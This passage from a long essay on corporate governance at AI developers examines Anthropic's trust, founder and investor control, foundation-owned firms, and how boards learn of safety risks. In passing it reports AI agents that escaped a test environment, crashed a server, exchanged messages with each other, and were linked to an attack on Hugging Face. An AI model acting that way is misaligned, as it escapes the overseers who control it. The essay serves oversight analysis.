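Anthropic's employees can vote with the founders to change the trust's powers, which gives them a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to get Altman back. If Anthropic's board dismissed Amodei over a safety dispute and most of the staff wanted him back, they could use this vote instead of threatening to resign, and the founders might then install a friendlier board. Nobody knows how quickly they could do this, but the possibility could make the trust's directors more hesitant to dismiss him.

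The same votes could protect the trust. Many employees may have joined Anthropic because of its public purpose, and they might refuse to help the founders escape a body meant to enforce it. Voting against the founders would be awkward, since they are also the employees' bosses, but a secret ballot would help.

Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. Staff who followed a dismissed Amodei to a competitor would therefore lose their say over the trust, which gives them a slight incentive to stay and vote instead. Researchers who leave for a competitor because they think Anthropic has become reckless also can no longer help defend the trust.

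### What founder control protects

The strongest argument for the founders' 50.1% is that it keeps investors from taking control of the company. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years as a public company asking shareholders for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Shareholders who lose patience can't win even one board seat against the founders, however many shares they buy.

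This also protects the trust. Under the 2023 arrangement, a large enough group of stockholders could have changed the trust against the trustees' wishes. Now no supermajority of the general vote is possible without the Class F share, so investors who wanted to remove the trust would first have to convince at least four of the seven founders, or divide them. The founders set up the trust and have pledged to give away most of their wealth, so they are more likely than a pension fund to defend it when doing so costs money.

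That argument depends on the founders staying as they are, but the board exists partly for the case in which they change, or are sincere but wrong. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked of a clash between commercial and safety interests, "who actually gets to say no?" The structure works very well if investors are pushing for a release and the founders resist. It is considerably weaker if Amodei wants the release. The trust's directors can outvote him only if all their seats are filled and they stay united, and even then, founders and employees can change the rules afterward.

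Mowshowitz also worries about what the founders want, because he read the filing as playing down both the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is an odd place to look for candor on these points, since it mainly informs investors about financial risks. But the trust's directors work for a company that has now made promises to those investors, and a founder who wants to reassure the market has a reason to avoid expensive delays.

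The trustees also aren't complete outsiders, because Anthropic designed the trust, chose its first members, and has had a chance to comment on later ones. That doesn't make them allies of Amodei. Bernanke, for one, hardly needs the position, and a famous trustee could embarrass the company by resigning. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) calls him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. Neither the trust nor a board majority made up of its directors is publicly known to have opposed Amodei on anything. Such disputes may have happened in private, but the trust's directors had a majority so briefly in 2026 that there has been little opportunity to test it.

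The trust should become more important as the founders leave. When fewer than three founders remain at the company and the Class F share disappears, ordinary shareholders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. The Class T share has no expiration date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. By then, though, the trustees will have been chosen by successors whom the present trustees picked, and the investors who now have no influence will hold three seats and all of the general vote.

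### Suppliers without votes

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, yet its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back. Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are in a comparable position. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% after the listing, before extra shares slightly diluted their stakes. Both companies hold Class N shares and supply Anthropic with computing power.

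The suppliers' contracts give them influence that their shares don't. The contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public version. If the board delayed a major model, Anthropic could therefore lose sales, and it might also miss a target and lose funding it had counted on. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

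Anthropic also has about $900 billion in commitments to suppliers, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. In ordering this much, Anthropic is assuming that its revenue will keep growing, so Amodei could fairly tell the directors that a long pause would put the company at risk.

Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for a few months if the trust's directors wanted to. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing. That is more than three times what it owes in the first year.

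## What have other AI companies and foundation-owned firms done?

At other AI companies, the founder or a parent company usually has final authority. Google refused to give its AI lab DeepMind an independent legal structure. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, can't remove Elon Musk from his job without his consent, and Mira Murati reportedly has more votes on the board of Thinking Machines Lab than all the other directors combined. Denmark has better precedents for a nonprofit that can overrule a company's leaders, because foundations there have controlled large businesses for generations.

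### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. According to 9to5Google, which drew on a profile in 1843 magazine, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, though that technology didn't exist yet. The published descriptions mention no power over who sat on DeepMind's board or who ran the laboratory.

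DeepMind's senior managers then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure. In late April 2021 they told staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The Verge reported that a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. A DeepMind spokesperson said the laboratory had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

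Even if Google had granted DeepMind independence, it would have been hard for DeepMind's board to refuse Google anything, because the laboratory depends on Google's parent group, Alphabet, for its money and staff. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 put its revenue at £1,325 million, all of it payment for research from other Alphabet companies. Those companies also employ DeepMind's entire workforce, and Google has promised in writing to keep the laboratory solvent.

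DeepMind's legal board had two directors in July 2025, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither a founder. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, an entry in the British company register, shows that a holding company has at least 75% of the votes and can appoint or remove directors. The accounts give DeepMind's mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but nobody outside Alphabet can hold DeepMind's managers to that.

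In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the laboratory, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis said he chose the change so that he could concentrate on the big picture. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

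Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on responsible AI from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. They may be wrong, but an independent board could at least have asked Google to justify the move.

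Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, chose to leave and announced a public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in it and supply its computing, so Dean may find, as DeepMind did, that legal freedom alone does not make a company independent.

### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

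Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI over whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that the public found out the following year, when CNBC obtained the state's records.

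Benefit corporation status did little to restrain xAI because the company could drop it without outside approval. OpenAI Group, by contrast, needs the OpenAI Foundation's approval to change its mission.

xAI then disappeared into Musk's other businesses. It took over his social media company X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as deals between companies under common control. If a listed company had made the second one, a special committee of independent directors, outside advisers and a stockholder vote would normally have followed, according to the columnist Matt Levine, whom The D&O Diary (2026) cites. SpaceX was still private.

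SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Musk was to remain its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of a nine-member board, as Wang (2026), in *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, reported. His control rests on Class B shares, which carry ten votes each:

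1. Class B holders elect a majority of the directors by themselves. Musk holds most of the Class B stock, so he chooses that majority.
2. All shareholders vote together on the remaining directors. Musk has most of the combined votes too, so he also chooses those.
3. Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, according to an excerpt of the filing that Wang and Binnie quoted.

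Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) reported that Musk holds 85% of the votes. When other insiders sell Class B shares, the shares convert to ordinary stock unless Musk buys them, so his share of the class grows as his colleagues sell.

Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who oversee public pension money in New York and California, objected in a letter to SpaceX that this made Musk "unfireable without his own consent". Before the sale, they estimated he would have about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity.

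Shareholders who dislike what Musk does have few other ways to press him. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, they need 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. They must also have held the shares for six months. The bylaws bar class actions and jury trials in disputes over how the company is run. SpaceX warned investors that courts might not enforce all of these restrictions.

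By comparison, Anthropic's founders have modest powers. They choose three of seven directors, whereas Musk chooses all nine.

### Murati's extra votes

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI. In 2025 she negotiated a $2 billion investment led by the firm Andreessen Horowitz. Garfinkle (2025), citing The Information, wrote in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that the terms would give her one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors four, and she would keep her majority even if investors added more directors.

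The founding team would also have shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. Murati could therefore defeat a motion to dismiss her as chief executive, if the extra votes count on that question, and outside investors would struggle to vote her off the board.

Greg Sands, an investor with 25 years' experience, told Garfinkle that he had seen such a clause only once before, a few weeks earlier. He thought it solved a real problem, because investors tend to gain board seats with each funding round until they outnumber the other directors. Nnamdi Okike, another investor, objected that it "invalidates the core function of the board". If one person wins every vote, the other directors can only advise.

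Both are right, but Sands's argument matters more at a company with a public purpose. Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, according to its entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia. Like Anthropic's founders, Murati can hold off investors who want to rush a product, but no majority of her board can stop her if she wants to rush it herself.

Murati's control did not keep her staff from leaving. In January 2026, she told employees at a meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, for poor performance and talking to competitors. Two more researchers resigned on Slack before the meeting ended, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that all three returned to OpenAI. The departures threatened a funding round that would have valued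 the company at $50 billion.

Murati had seen OpenAI's staff defeat its board in 2023, and no voting arrangement could have protected her from a smaller staff revolt. Her investors also keep some influence because she will need more money. Garfinkle noted that later funding rounds tend to restore ordinary board rules if a company performs poorly. That gives a chief executive good reason to worry about results, though not necessarily about safety.

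Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and became its chief executive in 2025. The company has disclosed little about its board or who could dismiss him.

### The Danish model

A Danish industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business and has no owners or members. Typically, an entrepreneur permanently gives it a controlling block of shares and sets out in its charter that the board should look after the company and spend any surplus on research or charity. Such foundations control the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk.

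Control usually passes from the foundation's board to the company's board, and then to the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. The foundation's board votes the foundation's shares to elect company directors. Those directors, together with some elected by employees, appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Under Danish law, executives can't chair a company's board or make up a majority of it, and the chief executives of large listed companies generally don't sit on the board.

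Denmark's official recommendations on foundation governance advise members of a foundation's board not to manage or sit on the board of a company the foundation controls, unless it is a wholly owned holding company. A foundation may depart from this advice if it explains why. The OpenAI Foundation's board overlaps with that of the company it controls, so the foundation would have to explain the overlap if these recommendations applied to it.

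Research on these companies supports the advice to some extent. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) covers 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Earlier studies had found that such companies were about as profitable as others, which surprised many economists because nobody at the top stood to gain personally from the profits. Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for example by whether the two had different people on their boards. Companies with greater separation did better. They suggest this is because a foundation's directors judge managers more objectively when they aren't managing the company themselves.

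This finding is directly relevant to OpenAI's defense of its overlapping boards, but it is based on a financial measure of success. Cause and effect also can't be fully separated, because a foundation may leave a company alone when it is doing well and step in when it is in trouble.

Foundations are also patient with chief executives. Thomsen and three colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and changed owners less often than other companies. In a much-quoted comparison from Thomsen's research, roughly 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, against about 10% of others. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of foundation ownership, since founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business.

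Low management turnover may mean that foundations let a good manager finish a long project without worrying about the next quarter's profits, or that they are slow to notice a bad one. A mission-driven company needs a board that is patient when a safety measure costs money but quick to notice when the chief executive is hiding something.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed that a foundation owner can also act quickly. Through a holding company, it had about 77% of the votes but only 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The company's share price had more than halved since mid-2024, mainly because the American company Eli Lilly was taking over the market.

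In May 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and now chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer. Mike Doustdar, a longtime Novo Nordisk executive, took over as chief executive in August.

The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about how much to change the board. The board, chaired by Helge Lund, proposed adding a few directors with new skills and keeping most of the existing ones. The foundation wanted a much larger change. Sørensen thought the directors had been too slow to recognize what was happening in the American market. The two sides couldn't agree, and on October 21 the company announced that seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders, including Lund, would leave. At a special meeting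 on November 14, the foundation used its votes to make Sørensen chair of the company.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation succeeded where OpenAI's board failed in 2023. It removed most of Novo Nordisk's directors within a month of the public announcement, only months after the chief executive had gone, and the company carried on. Several differences from OpenAI's case helped. The foundation didn't depend on the directors it was removing, because almost none of them sat on its own board. It had an experienced chair ready to take over, and no rival was offering to hire Novo Nordisk's entire staff. Investors had lost a lot of money, so many already wanted change.

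The outcome was less reassuring for board independence. The directors who left were independent of both management and the foundation. The new chair, Sørensen, had been chief executive for 16 years and had worked with many of the senior managers. He now chaired both the foundation and the company, which the Danish recommendations advise against. He knew enough to challenge Doustdar, but if his strategy went wrong, the foundation's directors would have to judge their own chair.

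Novo Nordisk's foundation acted because it thought the company was not competing hard enough, not to protect a public purpose from commercial pressure. The case is good evidence that a foundation with the votes and its own leadership can replace a board, but weak evidence that one would do so to slow down a profitable product.

### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation, an American nonprofit, has owned the Mozilla Corporation since 2005. The corporation makes the Firefox web browser and earns most of its money from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors, and they choose its chief executive. Like OpenAI, Mozilla combines a nonprofit owner with a technology business that depends on a much larger company.

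In March 2014, the Mozilla Corporation's board promoted Brendan Eich, a co-founder of Mozilla, to chief executive. Three directors left at about the same time. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had wanted an outsider, but Mozilla said they left for various reasons and that two had already planned to go. Then a $1,000 donation Eich had made in 2008 to a campaign against same-sex marriage in California drew widespread protest. Several Mozilla Foundation employees publicly called on him to resign, and he did so after less than two weeks in the job.

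Formal nonprofit control did not decide whether the chief executive stayed at Mozilla in 2014 or at OpenAI in 2023. The Mozilla Foundation had the legal power to remove Brendan Eich but apparently never had to use it, because pressure from employees, users and other companies made it impossible for him to stay as chief executive. Mozilla said its board had wanted him to stay in another role. At OpenAI, similar pressure from employees brought Sam Altman back.

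Mozilla's Mitchell Baker later chaired the foundation throughout her second period as the corporation's chief executive, from 2020 to February 2024. Her pay rose from about $3 million in 2020 to $6.9 million in 2022, while Firefox kept losing users to other browsers. Different directors may well have set her pay properly, and running a shrinking browser company against Google is a hard job. But Baker chaired the body that appointed those directors, so people who thought the raise was excessive had little reason to trust the process.

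### Who got their way

The table shows who chooses each company's directors, whether the chief executive belongs to the group that chooses them, and how disagreements ended.

| Company | Who chooses its directors | Is the chief executive part of that group? | How a disagreement ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Alphabet, through a holding company | No, DeepMind's head reports to Google's chief executive | Google ended the talks on independence |
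| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk, through his shares | Yes | xAI dropped its benefit status with no known opposition |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Shareholders, with extra votes for the founders | Yes | Murati fired a co-founder, and others left |
| Novo Nordisk | The foundation, apart from employees' directors | No | The foundation replaced seven directors |
| Mozilla Corporation | The Mozilla Foundation | Yes, from 2020 to 2024 | Eich resigned under pressure from staff and the public |

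Novo Nordisk is the only one of these companies where a nonprofit visibly overruled the board and the decision lasted. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar legal power but would mostly have to use it against its own members. Anthropic's trust is closer to the Danish recommendations because its trustees are separate from the company's board. But Anthropic's founders and employees can together change the trust's powers, while Novo Nordisk's managers and staff can't change the powers of the foundation that controls their company.

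## How does a board learn what management is doing?

The Novo Nordisk Foundation could see from the share price that its company was in trouble, but the directors of an AI company would have no similar public measure to show them that a model was dangerous. Helen Marsh, the director in the hypothetical case, could consider voting for a delay only because she knew the safety staff had asked for one. Outside directors usually learn such things from the managers whose work they are supposed to judge.

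OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group recommends. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman or a designated alternate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, but OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations. It also promised the committee regular technical reports, which make it harder for leadership to summarize the results too favorably.

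It isn't clear that a release at Anthropic has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule requiring it.

Directors can miss a lot even when every manager is honest. Suppose a warning from a test engineer has to pass through a team leader, the head of safety and the chief executive, and that each of them passes on 80% of the warnings they hear:

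0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

The directors hear about half the warnings. If a separate route carries half of all warnings, whatever happens on the first route, they hear about three-quarters:

1 − (0.49 × 0.5) = 0.76

The improvement is smaller if the same thing blocks both routes, such as employees' fear of losing their jobs.

### A right to look and a duty to ask

Delaware law gives every director the right to inspect the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. But a director has to know what to ask for, and Helen Toner could hardly have requested the plans for releasing ChatGPT when she didn't know a release was coming. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can't use this right at OpenAI Group because they aren't directors of that company. Kolter relies on the access that OpenAI promised the attorneys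 general it would give him.

Directors also have a duty to monitor the company, which Delaware's courts trace to *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over charges that included paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. William Allen, who then led the Court of Chancery, approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to them.

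The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors violate it if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its reports. An honest mistake is not a violation. Allen called a claim for breach of this duty possibly the hardest in corporate law for a stockholder to win.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that stockholders could at least get such a claim past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, had to recall all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had known of positive listeria tests in the two preceding years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

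Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient and let the case go ahead. Leo Strine, by then the chief justice, wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make an effort to monitor it themselves. The court also doubted that one director could fairly decide whether to sue the chief executive, whose family had supported the director's career and helped get a college building named after the director.

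Delaware's courts have since applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose directors had no committee for airplane safety when two of its planes crashed and killed 346 people. In 2023, a judge in a McDonald's case held that officers also have a duty to monitor, which includes reporting serious warnings to the board.

### What would a developer's board need to hear?

Severe risks from models are at least as central to OpenAI and Anthropic as listeria was to Blue Bell. OpenAI's directors probably meet the minimum, because their safety committee receives regular reports. They would face greater legal risk if they got a clear warning and did nothing. Since OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, they can no longer treat escaping AI agents as a remote possibility.

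However, judges have applied this duty mainly to violations of the law and have been reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. This leaves an important gap, because releasing a dangerous model can be legal. California has narrowed the gap by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a board that ignores a breach of its company's framework may now be ignoring a violation of the law.

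The court in Marchand didn't specify how a reporting system should work. For the worst risks, quarterly summaries are probably too slow, and a better system would have triggers that leave managers little discretion. For example, OpenAI's board could require staff to tell Kolter the same day if agents damage a system or leave their test environment, and to wait for his reply before restarting the test. When agents crashed a server in July 2026, this rule would have given Kolter three days to object before the tests resumed. (He may have known anyway, but OpenAI hasn't said so.)

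The rule wouldn't have caught the messages between agents in May, because no reporting system can pass on a danger that nobody has recognized. The triggers would also have to cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says its risk process applies to models released to the public and only "in some cases" to models used internally.

### Private meetings, agendas and the board's own advisers

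The easiest tool for a board to use is a meeting without executives. Both major American stock exchanges require the outside directors of listed companies, including controlled companies, to hold such meetings regularly, so Anthropic can't skip them. They take about an hour and may lose the board some of the chief executive's goodwill. But if the directors have read only management's papers, they will spend the hour discussing management's version of events. They can learn more by inviting the head of safety in alone, although that person still has to work for the chief executive afterward.

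An independent chair who sets the agenda can ask for papers on an awkward subject weeks before a meeting. Doing this takes up much of a part-time chair's week and can annoy managers, who have to prepare the papers. Management can still put the important page deep in a thick file, or persuade the chair beforehand that the subject can wait. At Anthropic, setting the agenda and requesting papers would fall to Reed Hastings, the lead independent director.

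Boards can also hire their own lawyers. A company's general counsel normally reports to the chief executive, which is awkward when the directors want advice about that person. Federal rules let the audit committee of a listed company hire its own advisers at the company's expense, but only for the committee's own work, mainly the accounts. Outside lawyers are expensive, and a firm that hopes for more work from management may be too lenient with it.

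Technical staff would probably be more useful to a safety committee than lawyers. Two or three researchers who answered only to the committee could read raw test results, sit in on the advisory group's meetings and tell the directors which questions to ask. Management could weaken them by restricting their access or, if it controlled the budget, by not replacing them when they left. The researchers might also hope to get a better-paid job in the company later.

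### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher who studies how AI companies manage risk, proposed in 2023 that developers of the most advanced models set up such a team. His article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, places it in a standard scheme with three "lines":

1. The teams that build and release models manage the risks of their own work.
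2. Risk and safety specialists advise those teams and challenge them.
3. Internal auditors check both and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Suppose a developer has promised that, before releasing any model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditors could pick four recent models, compare the test dates with the release dates, and interview the people who ran the tests. If one test finished after the model's release, the directors would hear about it from someone who had no part in the decision to release it.

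Schuett thinks auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for employees who want to report a problem. He also accepts that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that its benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognize a bad practice. He argues that AI companies should at least start with audit because other industries already use it, but he doesn't claim that it would be enough.

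A board can guard against management gaining influence over the chief auditor by keeping the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor. Finding a competent auditor is harder, because few people know enough about advanced models to audit the tests, and most of them either work for a developer or could earn far more at one. An auditor without that knowledge could confirm that a test took place but not that it was a good test.

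The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, doesn't. The New York rule doesn't require those auditors to examine the safety of AI models.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have less to fear from the chief executive, but the company controls what they see. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access after the Hugging Face attack. METR still produced a detailed report. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

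The program that followed on November 16 was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, as saying none of the participants can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

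Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but found that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Under the conditions he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

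These limits matter less if the evaluators can speak freely to the board. A company has good reason to keep trade secrets out of a public report, but its directors are entitled to know them. The safety committee could sign the contracts itself and receive the full findings, much as a listed company's audit committee hires the outside auditor. NPR does not mention such a reporting line in its account of the program.

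An evaluator's own interests can also limit what a board learns from it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a board might still reasonably prefer an evaluator that management is unlikely to buy or hire.

### Protected channels for staff

Employees usually know about a problem before any auditor does. An anonymous hotline lets them report it and costs little to run, but somebody has to investigate the reports, and some will be mistaken or malicious. Anonymity also gives limited protection, because if only five people saw a test result, their manager can guess who reported it. And if managers receive the reports, the board still depends on them to pass the information on.

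OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* to protect employees who raise concerns in good faith, and tells managers to pass serious issues on promptly. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let staff report violations anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and called for a way to send complaints about that executive to a board member.

California has made some of this compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The main rules on reporting apply to developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in yearly revenue:

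- The company must let employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents report anonymously. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act.
- It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response.
- It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.
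- If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

The third rule is unusually helpful for a board, because managers can't lawfully keep such reports to themselves. But they can take up to a quarter to pass them on. If an employee had reported the suspicious agents on June 27, 2026, the directors might not have heard until the end of September, more than two months after the attack became public. The fourth rule only removes the duty to show a report to the person it accuses. If that person is the chief executive, the act doesn't expressly forbid the company from sharing the report anyway.

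SB 53 also bars retaliation against these safety employees if they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over them, or another safety employee who can investigate or fix the problem. A researcher who writes privately to one outside director is less clearly protected. The director is not an employee, and a court might not accept that a single director has authority over a researcher, since boards act by majority vote. A board could remove the doubt by naming a director to receive reports and promising in writing to protect anyone who reports to that director.

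### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on October 1, 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers for violating its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization. The table gives the researchers' side, from their letter and social media posts.

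| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | What the dispute was about | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still changing |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of the program for written safety arguments | Access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
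| Mikita Balesni | Research on monitoring models, including work with other companies | Material he shared outside OpenAI | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |

OpenAI disputes this version. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the reason for his dismissal in person, and that he got nothing in writing.

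Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence. It may have good reasons, such as the privacy of the people involved. Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which the company has good reason to protect from spies. The researchers, meanwhile, want to restore their reputations. Even if all three broke the rules, colleagues who don't know which rules they broke may decide it is safest to say nothing to anyone.

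The three researchers probably couldn't rely on whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on social media that California protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Nolan, who quotes him, agreed that the three were unlikely to qualify on the facts known in early October. Bullock thought the law was probably right to draw the line there. If so, internal reporting has to work, because it is one of the few routes the law protects.

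### Did the board know?

Nothing public shows whether OpenAI's directors knew about the dismissals in advance, or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the investigation. The committee had not publicly answered the researchers' letter by early December 2026.

The letter suggests that some directors knew about Balesni's work. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he had done it "in coordination and discussion with board members" and top executives. They also mentioned rumors about a shared "board-level memo", but said OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them. If someone did leak a memo written for the board, the directors would have their own reason to support discipline, since managers write less candidly when they expect leaks. If the rumor is false, a director who had worked with Balesni would be well placed to correct it.

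Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had received a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. According to him, managers were unhappy because the directors had then pressed them about it. OpenAI had dismissed him that April over an alleged leak, and he later said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

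If his account is accurate, the information reached the board and the directors used it, but they didn't protect the person who had supplied it. They could protect such people in future by requiring their own approval before the company disciplines anyone who has recently reported a safety concern to them. This would slow management down somewhat, and an employee who expected to be dismissed might file a report for protection, so the directors, or lawyers working for them, would have to review the evidence in each case. They could have reviewed the evidence for all three researchers in October 2026 and announced the result without revealing any secrets.

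### The author of the safety reports resigns

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the three dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

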